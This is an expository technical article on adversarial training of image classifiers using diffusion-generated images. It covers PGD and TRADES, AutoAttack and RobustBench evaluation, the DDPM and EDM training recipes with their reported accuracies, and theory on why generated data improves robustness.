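# Adversarial training on diffusion-generated images

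## Background: adversarial training and its need for data

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more resistant to deliberate tampering with their input. An attack algorithm alters each training image slightly, within a fixed limit, to cause mistakes, and the classifier trains on the altered images. It is one of the few defenses that have held up against increasingly strong attacks. However, it needs far more images than ordinary training, and the small datasets researchers use to study it do not contain enough. Since 2021, researchers have usually addressed this shortage by producing millions more images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and adding them to the training set.

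### Adversarial examples and the training objective

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each class. For nearly every picture that an ordinary classifier gets right, there is an adversarial example, a second picture that looks the same to a person but that the classifier gets wrong. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary network that classified 96.4% of unaltered test images correctly. When they attacked the same images by shifting each pixel value by at most 8/255, its accuracy fell to zero.

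The limit of 8/255 is part of a threat model, which states what changes the attacker may make. Digital images store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to eight levels. A 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 of these values, and the attacker may change all of them at once. If δ is the change to an image x, the allowed set is S = {δ : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε}, where the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest entry and ε = 8/255. Another common threat model, ℓ2, limits the Euclidean length of δ instead. In both cases the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights.

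These limits are conventions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that researchers pick them so that the true label should stay the same. They add that resistance to small changes of this kind is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A real attacker could also rotate the picture or shift its colors.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defense down as two nested optimization problems:

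$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, and L for the loss, which grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change (the outer minimum). In practice, for each batch of images, the training program first runs an attack, then updates the weights on the attacked images as though they were ordinary data.

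Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on projected gradient descent (PGD), which approaches the maximum in small steps. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. PGD starts from a random point within ε of the original image and uses only the gradient's sign, moving every value by the same amount α at each step. The projection Π then brings any value that is more than ε from the original back within that limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) use the now-standard setting for small images, ten steps of 2/255. Ten such steps could change a pixel value by 20/255, but the projection limits the change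 to 8/255. Because each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, they estimate that one adversarial training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

To test whether PGD comes close to the true maximum, Mądry's group restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not do much better. Their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

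### The TRADES loss

The classifier with the best clean accuracy can have the worst robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give a toy example in which the data are points on a line divided into intervals of length ε, with labels that alternate between intervals. A classifier that follows the labels exactly is right on every unaltered point but wrong on every attacked one, because an attack can always move a point into a neighboring interval. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack.

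Photographs are less extreme, but the same accounting applies to them. A classifier's robust error is the sum of its ordinary errors and its boundary errors, the latter being images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. The loss that Zhang's group built on this, TRADES, has one term for each:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; \beta \max_{x' \in x+S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

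The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image x. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL to compare the network's predicted probabilities for x with those for the attacked image x′. D_KL is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. PGD again generates x′, but here it increases the divergence instead of the classification loss.

The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, who write the weight as 1/λ, swept it with a small network on CIFAR-10. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 44.7% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%. Most of the later work with diffusion models on CIFAR-10 uses β = 5.

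The second term does not contain the label y, so a training program can compute it on any image, labeled or not. This made it natural to look for more images.

### Measuring robustness: AutoAttack, RobustBench and the datasets

Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which every attack tried has failed. It is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, since a better attack can only lower it. For example, the 2017 CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps, and 45.8% against 20 steps.

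For some years, weak testing was the field's main problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures of PGD to its fixed step size and others to the usual cross-entropy loss. If a network's raw outputs are large enough to give its chosen class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero, and PGD can fail even when the network is not robust. Dividing the raw outputs by a constant doesn't change the network's decisions, but it was enough to make the attack work again on one published defense.

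Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that leaves the tester nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image. The attacks run in sequence, each only on the images for which the earlier ones failed. Croce and Hein applied the set to more than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

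RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its maintainers rerun the evaluation themselves and list the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, contain random components, or solve an optimization problem for each input, because these features tend to obstruct attacks without making the classifier more robust. The leaderboard also marks models trained on extra data, which, as Croce and colleagues note, gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. A model trained on generated images is not marked if the generator learned only from the benchmark's training set. For example, an early-2021 entry trained on a million synthetic images is listed as a model without extra data.

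In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard (ℓ∞, ε = 8/255) in July 2026. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on clean images, so even this model loses about six points of clean accuracy in exchange for robustness.

Three datasets of 32-by-32-pixel color images carry most of the evidence:

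- **CIFAR-10** has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.
- **CIFAR-100** has the same number of images spread over 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images for each.
- **SVHN** (Street View House Numbers) shows digits from photographs of house numbers. It has about 73,000 core training images and a further 531,000 easier ones.

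RobustBench has boards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet but none for SVHN, so figures for SVHN come from individual papers.

### The shortage of images, and where the first extra ones came from

CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough to train an ordinary classifier but too few to train a robust one. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) reported results for the best model then known on CIFAR-10, a WRN-70-16, which is a wide residual network with 267 million parameters. The model's robust accuracy was 65.87% when it was trained with additional real images and 57.14% without them.

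A gap of almost nine points is large for this field. Gowal and colleagues report that, among models trained without extra data, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44% for Mądry's network to 53% with TRADES, and then to 57% after a careful search over training settings. That 13-point gain took years of work on losses and tuning, and training on more images added two thirds as much again.

In a simple statistical model, robust learning provably needs many more examples than ordinary learning. Further evidence that adversarial training needs more data came from robust overfitting, in which adversarially trained networks tend to get worse on attacked test images late in training while still improving on the training set.

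The additional real images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from internet search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of that collection, so the rest was an obvious source of similar images. Because most of the collection shows things outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Carmon's group trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each class and one for everything else. They took the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each class, leaving out any close to an image in the CIFAR-10 test set. This gave 500,000 new images without human labels.

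Carmon and colleagues labeled the new images with a procedure they call robust self-training. An ordinary classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 alone, assigns each new image a pseudo-label. A second network then trains with the TRADES loss on the original and new images together. With a 36-million-parameter WRN-28-10, this gave 62.5% robust accuracy against the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES model. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. In ordinary training, the same half million images added only 0.4 points to clean accuracy. The data shortage is thus specific to robustness, since the original 50,000 images were already nearly enough for ordinary training.

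Even fairly rough extra images helped. Robustness still improved noticeably when the group diluted the new images with random ones until only half were relevant. Using only 100,000 of the images, a fifth of the total, gave about half of the gain, although the group warns that tuning difficulties make this trend less clear.

Having true labels mattered even less. SVHN allowed a clean test of this because its 531,000 extra images have true labels that can be hidden. Under a milder attack limit of 4/255, training on the core set alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images raised it to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels. Robust training therefore needed more images, and a classifier could label them well enough. This matters for later work because a generator can produce unlimited images, which nobody could label entirely by hand.

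MIT later took down the source, 80 Million Tiny Images. Its creators had collected the images automatically, using nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, as search terms, and nobody had vetted the nouns. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) documented ethnic slurs among the labels, with counts and examples. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images were labeled with one particular racial slur, and the collection also included photographs taken up women's skirts without consent.

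In the summer of 2020, after press coverage of the audit, the collection's creators at MIT and New York University took it offline, apologized, and asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. They explained in a statement, reprinted by The Next Web (2020), that manual inspection could not guarantee a clean set because there were too many images and they were too small for people to recognize reliably.

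CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stayed in use, as did the published results that relied on the half million extra images. But a method is a poor basis for further work if other laboratories have been asked to delete the data it depends on. Gowal and colleagues mention the withdrawal and present generated images as a way to do without the collection.

### Diffusion models and the Fréchet inception distance

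A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise from images. To train it, one takes a real picture x, picks a noise level σ at random, and adds random noise n of that strength to every pixel value. The network D receives the noisy picture and the noise level and returns its estimate of the original. Training reduces the squared error, in one common form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma,n}\,\big\| D(x + n;\, \sigma) - x \big\|^2$$

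Denoising requires only small corrections when there is little noise. At high noise, very little of the original image remains, so the best available estimate is a blurry average of all the training images that could lie under the noise.

Sampling runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the clean picture and the sampler moves part of the way toward this estimate. The result, now slightly less noisy, goes back into the network. The outlines form before the details. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so there is no fixed limit on how many one can make. The network can also take a class, such as "frog", as input, which gives each picture a label.

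Two diffusion model designs recur in the literature on adversarial training. The denoising diffusion probabilistic model of 2020 (DDPM), in its original form, takes about a thousand steps to generate an image. The elucidating diffusion model of 2022 (EDM) needs about 20, as Wang, Pang and colleagues point out in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). Using fewer steps greatly reduces the computation needed to generate millions of images.

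To compare generators, researchers mostly use the Fréchet inception distance (FID). They pass a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception, an existing classification network, and record for each image a list of internal features. They then summarize each set by the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of its features and compute

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

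with r for real and g for generated. Lower is better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score zero. The mean shifts if the generated pictures look systematically wrong, and the covariance shrinks if they are too much alike, so FID responds to both faults.

The score also detects differences that people miss. Wang and colleagues report CIFAR-10 scores of 3.17 for DDPM and 1.97 for EDM, but describe the two models' images as visually indistinguishable. The score depends on the number of sampling steps, too. Bartoldson and colleagues measured 35.54 for EDM images made in five steps, 2.48 with ten steps and 1.82 with 20.

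FID misses several things that matter for training a classifier. It scores a set of images as a whole, so it can't be used to judge a single image. It ignores labels, so a set in which every cat is labeled "dog" scores as well as a correctly labeled one. And because FID on CIFAR-10 is usually computed against the training set, a generator that only reproduced its training images would score nearly perfectly while giving the classifier nothing new.

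## The training recipe, step by step

The recipe starts with only a benchmark's own training set, such as the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Researchers train an image generator and an ordinary classifier on these images, then use both to build a much larger labeled set. They then run adversarial training on the original and generated images together. A group at DeepMind developed this recipe in 2021, using DDPM as the generator. A 2023 version changed little except the generator, and most later work builds on that version.

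### The 2021 version, with DDPM images

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, tried DDPM images alongside simpler ways of stretching a dataset, such as pasting part of one picture into another. The group later gave generated images a paper of their own, the one by Gowal and colleagues. Its procedure has three steps:

1. Train an unconditional generator and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the original images. An unconditional generator takes no class as input, so its pictures come without labels.
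2. Generate a large number of images and have the ordinary classifier label them.
3. Train the robust classifier on batches that mix original and generated images in a fixed proportion.

For CIFAR-10, the group used a DDPM that was already available online. They checked with its creators that it had been trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, since otherwise their results would have depended on external data. For CIFAR-100 and SVHN, they trained their own. They chose DDPM after comparing several kinds of generator. A WRN-28-10 reached 60.73% robust accuracy with a million DDPM images, compared with 58.17% with images from the runner-up, StyleGAN2.

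Gowal and colleagues write the third step as one objective with two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \hat{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, f(x))\Big]$$

D is the original training set, D̂ is the generator's output, and f(x) is the label the ordinary classifier gives a generated image x. Each part is the usual adversarial training objective. The mixing factor α sets their relative weight, from only generated images at α = 0 to only original images at α = 1.

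In practice, α is the fraction of each batch drawn from the original images. With α = 0.3 and a batch of 1,024, that is about 307 original images and 717 generated ones. Fixing the proportion matters because the two collections differ greatly in size. If the program pooled 50,000 original images with a million generated ones and drew at random, fewer than 5% of the images in a batch would be originals. With 50 million generated images, the figure would be 0.1%.

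In the formula, D̂ is an endless supply of images, but generating new ones during training would be slow, so the group generated a fixed pool in advance and drew from it repeatedly. They also replaced L with the TRADES loss.

### Pseudo-labels and the selection of images

The labeling classifier in the 2021 work was a WRN-28-10 with 95.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. The same architecture reached 79.98% on CIFAR-100. If accuracy were the same on generated images, about 4% of the pseudo-labels would be wrong for CIFAR-10 and about 20% for CIFAR-100.

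Such errors do less harm than one might expect. When Gowal and colleagues used labels from a model with only 74.47% accuracy, the WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy and the larger WRN-70-16 reached 59.83%, compared with 60.73% and 63.58% with the better labeler. A 21-point drop in labeling accuracy thus lowered robust accuracy by 2.58 and 3.75 points. Both networks still beat 57.14%, the best earlier result without extra data.

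The TRADES loss probably explains this. Its second term does not use the label, so even a mislabeled image trains the network to keep its prediction stable under attack.

Rebuffi and colleagues also selected their images, as Carmon's group had done with pictures from the internet. They generated five million, scored each with the labeling classifier, and kept the 100,000 highest-scoring images for each class. The internet collection included pictures from outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but a generator trained on CIFAR-10 should rarely produce these, so selection should mostly remove malformed or ambiguous images.

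Selection also made the generated dataset less like CIFAR-10 as a whole. Rebuffi and colleagues measured an FID of 3.28 for DDPM's output before selection and 6.84 for the million selected images. This is presumably because a classifier is most confident about typical, easy pictures, and CIFAR-10 contains many that are neither. The later paper by Gowal and colleagues gives an FID of 3.15 for its million DDPM images, close to the figure before selection. But the two papers report exactly the same accuracies for the networks trained on DDPM images, so comparing them doesn't show whether selection helped.

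### The 2023 version, with EDM images

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a better diffusion model would give a more robust classifier, so they kept the DeepMind training code's basic setup and replaced the DDPM images with images from EDM. The main differences are these:

| | DDPM version (Rebuffi and colleagues) | EDM version (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Unconditional | Class-conditional |
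| Source of labels | Ordinary classifier | Class given to the generator |
| Pool for CIFAR-10 | 1 million, selected from 5 million | 1 million, selected from 5 million, or up to 50 million without selection |
| FID of the generator on CIFAR-10 | 3.28 | 1.82 |
| Real share | 30% | 30% with 1 million images, 20% with more |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 512 to 2,048 |
| Length of training | 800 epochs | 400 to 2,400 epochs |

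The change to a class-conditional generator removes the labeling step and makes it easy to produce the same number of images for each class.

Wang and colleagues still used the ordinary classifier to select images for the one-million pool. For CIFAR-10, they generated 500,000 images per class, scored them with the classifier, and kept the top 20%. For CIFAR-100, they generated 50,000 per class and kept 10,000. They skipped selection for all larger pools, and for SVHN pools of any size.

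Skipping the selection step seems to have done no harm. With the same network, batch size and number of epochs, training on all five million generated images gave 64.05% robust accuracy, while training on the selected million gave 63.35%. This comparison changes both the number of images and the selection, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. It does show that discarding four fifths of the images was no better than using them all, and the discarded images took just as much compute to generate.

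The loss is TRADES with β = 5 for both CIFAR datasets and β = 6 for SVHN. The training attack takes ten PGD steps of 2/255, or 1.25/255 on SVHN. The optimizer is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each batch, with a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0005. Its learning rate, which scales each update, starts at 0.2 and follows a cosine curve. As is standard, the program also pads each training image at the edges, crops it back to size at a random position, and sometimes mirrors it.

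Two further settings need some explanation. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, which trails behind the ones in training:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta, \qquad \tau = 0.995$$

After each update, the averaged copy of the weights moves 0.5% of the way toward the current weights, so it reflects roughly the last 200 updates. The researchers test this copy and discard the weights it was averaged from. They also discourage extreme confidence with label smoothing of 0.1, which takes a tenth of the target probability from the labeled class and spreads it evenly over all classes. With ten classes, the target for an image of a frog is 91% frog and 1% for each other class.

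Wang's group set aside 1,024 of the original training images for validation. After every epoch, they attacked these images with 40 PGD steps, and they kept the version of the network that did best.

### How many sampling steps the images need

The number of denoising steps per image determines the quality of the pool and how long it takes to generate. To choose this number, Wang and colleagues generated a separate pool for each of eight settings, with and without class-conditioning. They trained a WRN-28-10 on a million images from each pool for 400 epochs. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for six of the eight settings.

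| Sampling steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24% | 2.00 | 62.31% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 30 | 1.86 | 63.25% | 1.99 | 62.33% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Twenty steps gave the lowest FID and the highest robust accuracy in both columns, and became the standard setting for CIFAR-10. The choice between 15, 20 and 30 steps hardly matters, though. Their class-conditional robust accuracies differ by no more than 0.12 points, which is the standard deviation Wang and colleagues found when they repeated the 20-step training five times. Cutting the steps to ten lowers robust accuracy by about half a point, and at five steps the images become much worse.

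In the same group's experiments, the same network reached 54.37% without generated data, so the million five-step images added about three points despite being visibly poor. The five-step figure may be slightly too high, since Wang and colleagues report 57.33% under plain 40-step PGD, which is normally a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

Class-conditional images gave more robust classifiers than unconditional ones at every number of sampling steps, by 0.6 to 0.9 points. Wang and colleagues connect this with their lower FID, but FID cannot fully explain it. Class-conditional images made in ten steps have a worse FID than unconditional ones made in 20 (2.48 against 1.96), yet they gave the more robust classifier (62.81% against 62.45%). Labels are another plausible reason, because FID does not take them into account. The unconditional images were pseudo-labeled by a classifier with 96.15% accuracy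 on real test images, so some of their labels must have been wrong.

In a cleaner test of image quality, Wang's group kept the generator's weights fixed and changed only the sampler, the procedure that turns the network's estimates into a picture. They used an unconditional diffusion model from 2021. With its original sampler, the images had an FID of 10.06, and the classifier trained on them reached 60.53% robust accuracy. With EDM's sampler, the same network produced images with an FID of 2.98 in about the same time, and robust accuracy rose to 61.46%.

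Unlike the older sampler, EDM's makes a trial move at each step, runs the network a second time at the new position, and uses the average of the two estimated directions for the actual move. Twenty steps therefore require about 40 passes through the network, still far fewer than the thousand or so of the original DDPM.

For CIFAR-100 and SVHN, Wang and colleagues trained their own EDMs and chose 25 sampling steps based on FID alone. Compared with DDPM, EDM lowered FID from 5.58 to 2.09 on CIFAR-100 and from 4.89 to 1.39 on SVHN, which were larger improvements than on CIFAR-10.

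### One run in numbers

The largest CIFAR-10 run in the 2023 paper trained a WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs on a pool of 50 million generated images. The word "epoch" is misleading here, since it normally means one pass over all the data. In this literature it means 50,000 images, the size of the original training set, whatever their source. The run therefore had

$$2{,}000 \times 50{,}000 = 100 \text{ million}$$

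presentations, each of one image to the network.

At a real share of 20%, original images account for 20 million of the 100 million presentations. There are only 50,000 originals, so the network trained on each about 400 times. The other 80 million presentations are draws from the pool of 50 million generated images, an average of 1.6 per image. If the draws are random and independent, the chance that a particular generated image never comes up is e^(−1.6), or about 20%, so about ten million of them would have played no part in the training.

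Each batch held 1,024 images, about 205 original and 819 generated, and the run took nearly 98,000 weight updates. Before each update, the program attacked every image in the batch with ten PGD steps, for a total of a billion per-image steps over the run. The resulting network correctly classified 93.25% of clean test images and 70.69% under AutoAttack.

The 2021 recipe reused its generated images far more. Over 800 epochs, the network was shown 40 million images, 28 million of them drawn from a pool of one million generated images. Each generated image thus came up about 28 times, and each original about 240 times. Gowal and colleagues' longest run combined 2,000 epochs with 100 million DDPM images, so each generated image came up at most once on average. It reached 66.10%. A bigger pool means fewer repetitions of each generated image unless training also gets longer. In these runs, an original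 image always comes up many more times than a generated one.

### Generators in recent recipes

In the first major follow-up, Bartoldson and colleagues kept the training settings and looked for better images. They used EDM and two newer generators. PFGM++, a close relative of diffusion models based on equations from electrostatics, reached an FID of 1.76 in 18 steps. Discriminator Guidance, which corrects the sampling with a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, reached 1.65 in 20 steps. For their most robust models, they mixed one original image with every seven generated ones, so 12.5% of the images were real.

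Work from 2026 largely reuses the 2023 images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) calls the recipe of Wang and colleagues the state-of-the-art framework for adversarial training and lists three other papers from 2024 and 2025 that use it. Huang and colleagues used the pools of 1, 20 and 50 million EDM images that Wang's group had released, and for wide residual networks they copied the training settings exactly. They added a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features toward those of the EDM network. They needed another generator only for ImageNet's larger images, where they made four million with LightningDiT, a diffusion model from 2025.

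Even the 2021 images are still in use. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), which tests backdoor detection on robust classifiers, reports training them on a million DDPM images for CIFAR-10 and another million for CIFAR-100. Generated images made up 70% of each batch, and training lasted 400 epochs, as in the DeepMind work.

Convenience is probably one reason for this lack of change, since anyone can download the finished pools. Another is that newer generators have little room to improve at 32 by 32 pixels. Going from EDM to Discriminator Guidance lowers the FID by only 0.17. In the sampling-step experiment, going from ten steps to 20 lowered the FID about four times as much and raised robust accuracy by half a point. Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality might not even be the main reason generated data helps.

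## Theory: why images from a model of the training set can help

The generator and the labeling classifier learn only from the original training images, so a million generated images seem unable to contain anything about frogs or trucks that the 50,000 originals lack. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) write in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* that generated images add no information beyond the original data, yet still improve robustness.

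The premise follows from the data-processing inequality, which implies that anything computed from a dataset and some random numbers cannot hold more information about the data's source than the dataset does. But this limits only the best classifier anyone could derive from the 50,000 images. Adversarial training may extract much less information than the images contain, in which case training on generated images could recover some of the rest. The objection is therefore decisive only if adversarial training already makes nearly perfect use of its data.

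### A model in which generated images cannot help

In at least one simple case, it does. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of points in d dimensions, each a round Gaussian cloud:

$$y \in \{-1,+1\} \text{ with equal probability}, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\| = \sqrt{d}, \quad \sigma \le c\, d^{1/4}$$

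The clouds have opposite centers, θ* and −θ*. Noise of size up to about d^(1/4) hides the signal in each coordinate, which has size about 1. The learner has to estimate θ* from labeled examples.

For ordinary classification, a single labeled example (x, y) is enough to get an error of at most 1% with high probability. The learner sets w = yx and classifies a new point by the sign of its inner product with w. This works because the weak signals of all d coordinates add up while the noise mostly cancels.

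Now let an attacker shift every coordinate by up to ε. The learner can still succeed by averaging yx over n examples, but n has to be of the order ε²√d. To see why, compare the sizes involved. The signal contributes about d to the inner product. The attacker can subtract ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With few examples, most of each weight is leftover noise of size d^(1/4)/√n, so this sum is about d^(5/4)/√n. The signal is larger than the attack only if

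$$d > \varepsilon\, \frac{d^{5/4}}{\sqrt{n}}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad n > \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is barely better than random guessing. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed grows with √d, so doubling the width and height of an image would double that number.

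The lower bound covers any algorithm, and the version that Carmon and colleagues state includes algorithms that use random numbers. A program that fits a generator to n examples, draws a million samples from it and trains on everything is one such algorithm, so the objection is correct in this model. We can also see this directly, because a generator fitted to the examples would center its samples on the estimate w, and averaging a million of them would only give back w.

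Fresh images can help, even without labels. Carmon's group proved that if n₀ labeled examples suffice for ordinary classification, adding n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) unlabeled examples, up to a constant factor, suffices for robust classification. A classifier trained on the labeled examples gives the new points pseudo-labels that are right more often than wrong, so averaging the points with these labels cancels out their noise and still gives a vector that points toward θ*. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. These theorems assume that the extra images come from the true distribution, so they justify training on half a million pictures from the internet but not on pictures from a generator.

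A second model from Schmidt's group suggests a way around the objection. In it, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, and each is slightly more likely to match its class's pattern than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each input value to +1 or −1 needs no more examples for robust classification than for ordinary classification, since a small shift cannot change a rounded value. The rounding step builds in a fact about the data, so the learner does not have to infer it from the examples. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white, this step greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness.

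No such simple trick works for photographs, but Schmidt and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 leave room for improvement. Their network correctly classified all of the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images.

### Sufficient conditions for generated images to work

Gowal and colleagues asked what would have to be true for training on generated images to give a classifier as robust as training on the true distribution. They call an image realistic if the true distribution can produce it, and they assume that no two realistic images with different labels lie within the attack limit of each other. They then state four conditions:

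1. **Accurate labels.** The ordinary classifier that labels the generated images is right on every realistic image.
2. **Accurate generator.** The generator produces every set of realistic images with the same probability as the true distribution.
3. **No adversarial samples.** The generator never produces an unrealistic image that lies within the attack limit of a realistic one and to which the labeling classifier gives a different label.
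4. **Coverage.** The generator has some chance, however small, of producing an image in any region of realistic images.

Their first proposition is for a network of limited capacity, which cannot fit everything and has to compromise. For such a network, accurate labels and an accurate generator are sufficient. This follows directly because, under these two conditions, the training objective on generated images is the same as the objective on the true distribution.

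The second proposition assumes a network of unlimited capacity and replaces the assumption of an accurate generator with the much weaker conditions 3 and 4. Since no two nearby images have conflicting labels, the network can reach zero robust training error on the generated images. The generator reaches every region of realistic images, and the labels there are correct. An error on realistic images would therefore also cause an error on generated ones, so zero error on the generated images implies zero error on the real ones.

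In this argument, a generated image mainly serves as a point around which to make the network's predictions stable. The network doesn't need to learn anything new about frogs from it, because the labeling classifier already recognizes frogs. The argument doesn't conflict with Schmidt's lower bound, because Gowal's group rules out points with different labels lying arbitrarily close together, which can happen in Schmidt's setting, where the two Gaussian clouds overlap.

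However, the conditions assume away much of the objection. Nobody can learn the exact distribution of photographs from 50,000 examples, and a classifier with 95.68% test accuracy is not right on every realistic image. The second proposition doesn't require a perfect generator, but it does require unlimited capacity and, in effect, unlimited samples. If the generator reaches a region once in a trillion draws, that region satisfies the coverage condition but contributes nothing to a real training run.

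To see how capacity and coverage interact, Gowal and colleagues treated the output of one generator, BigGAN, as the true distribution, which they could then sample at will. They trained networks on a mixture of 99% crude random images and 1% BigGAN images and tested them on new BigGAN images. When the 1% included all ten classes, the large WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than the small ResNet-18. The difference between networks shrank as the share of BigGAN images rose. Both results agree with the propositions, in which capacity can make up for a poor generator if coverage is sufficient.

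### Blurry images and nearest neighbors

The group made the crude random images with the simplest generator it could think of. For each CIFAR-10 class, it computed the mean and covariance of the 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples from the Gaussian with those values. The samples are extremely blurry patches of color, with an FID of 117.62. Training with them still raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 55.37%.

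This gain of 0.93 points came with 80% real images. It is larger than the usual variation between runs, which was ±0.39 points across ten networks trained without generated data, but not by a wide margin, and the group picked the best of several mixtures. The stronger evidence is that every mixture they tried between 50% and 90% real images did better than real images alone. New information cannot be the reason, since a mean and a covariance contain less information than the images they were computed from.

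Gowal's group explains the result with the coverage condition, which a Gaussian meets because it can in principle produce any image. But a million draws are very unlikely to include a realistic one, so the explanation is weaker in practice than in theory. Xing's group offers another explanation, discussed below.

For better generators, Gowal and colleagues measured how well the images would complement the training set, which they called complementarity. They took 10,000 images each from the training set, the test set and the generator, and represented each image by its Inception features, as for FID. For every generated image, they found which set contained its nearest neighbor. With an ideal generator, each set would contain the nearest neighbors of one third of the generated images, since these would be no closer to the training set than to unseen real images or to one another. Coverage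 is the share of test images that are the closest test image to at least one generated image.

| Source of images | Nearest neighbor in training set | In test set | Among generated images | Coverage of test set | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixup | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% | 45.61% | – |
| Gaussian fit | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.24% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 33.76% | 55.51% |
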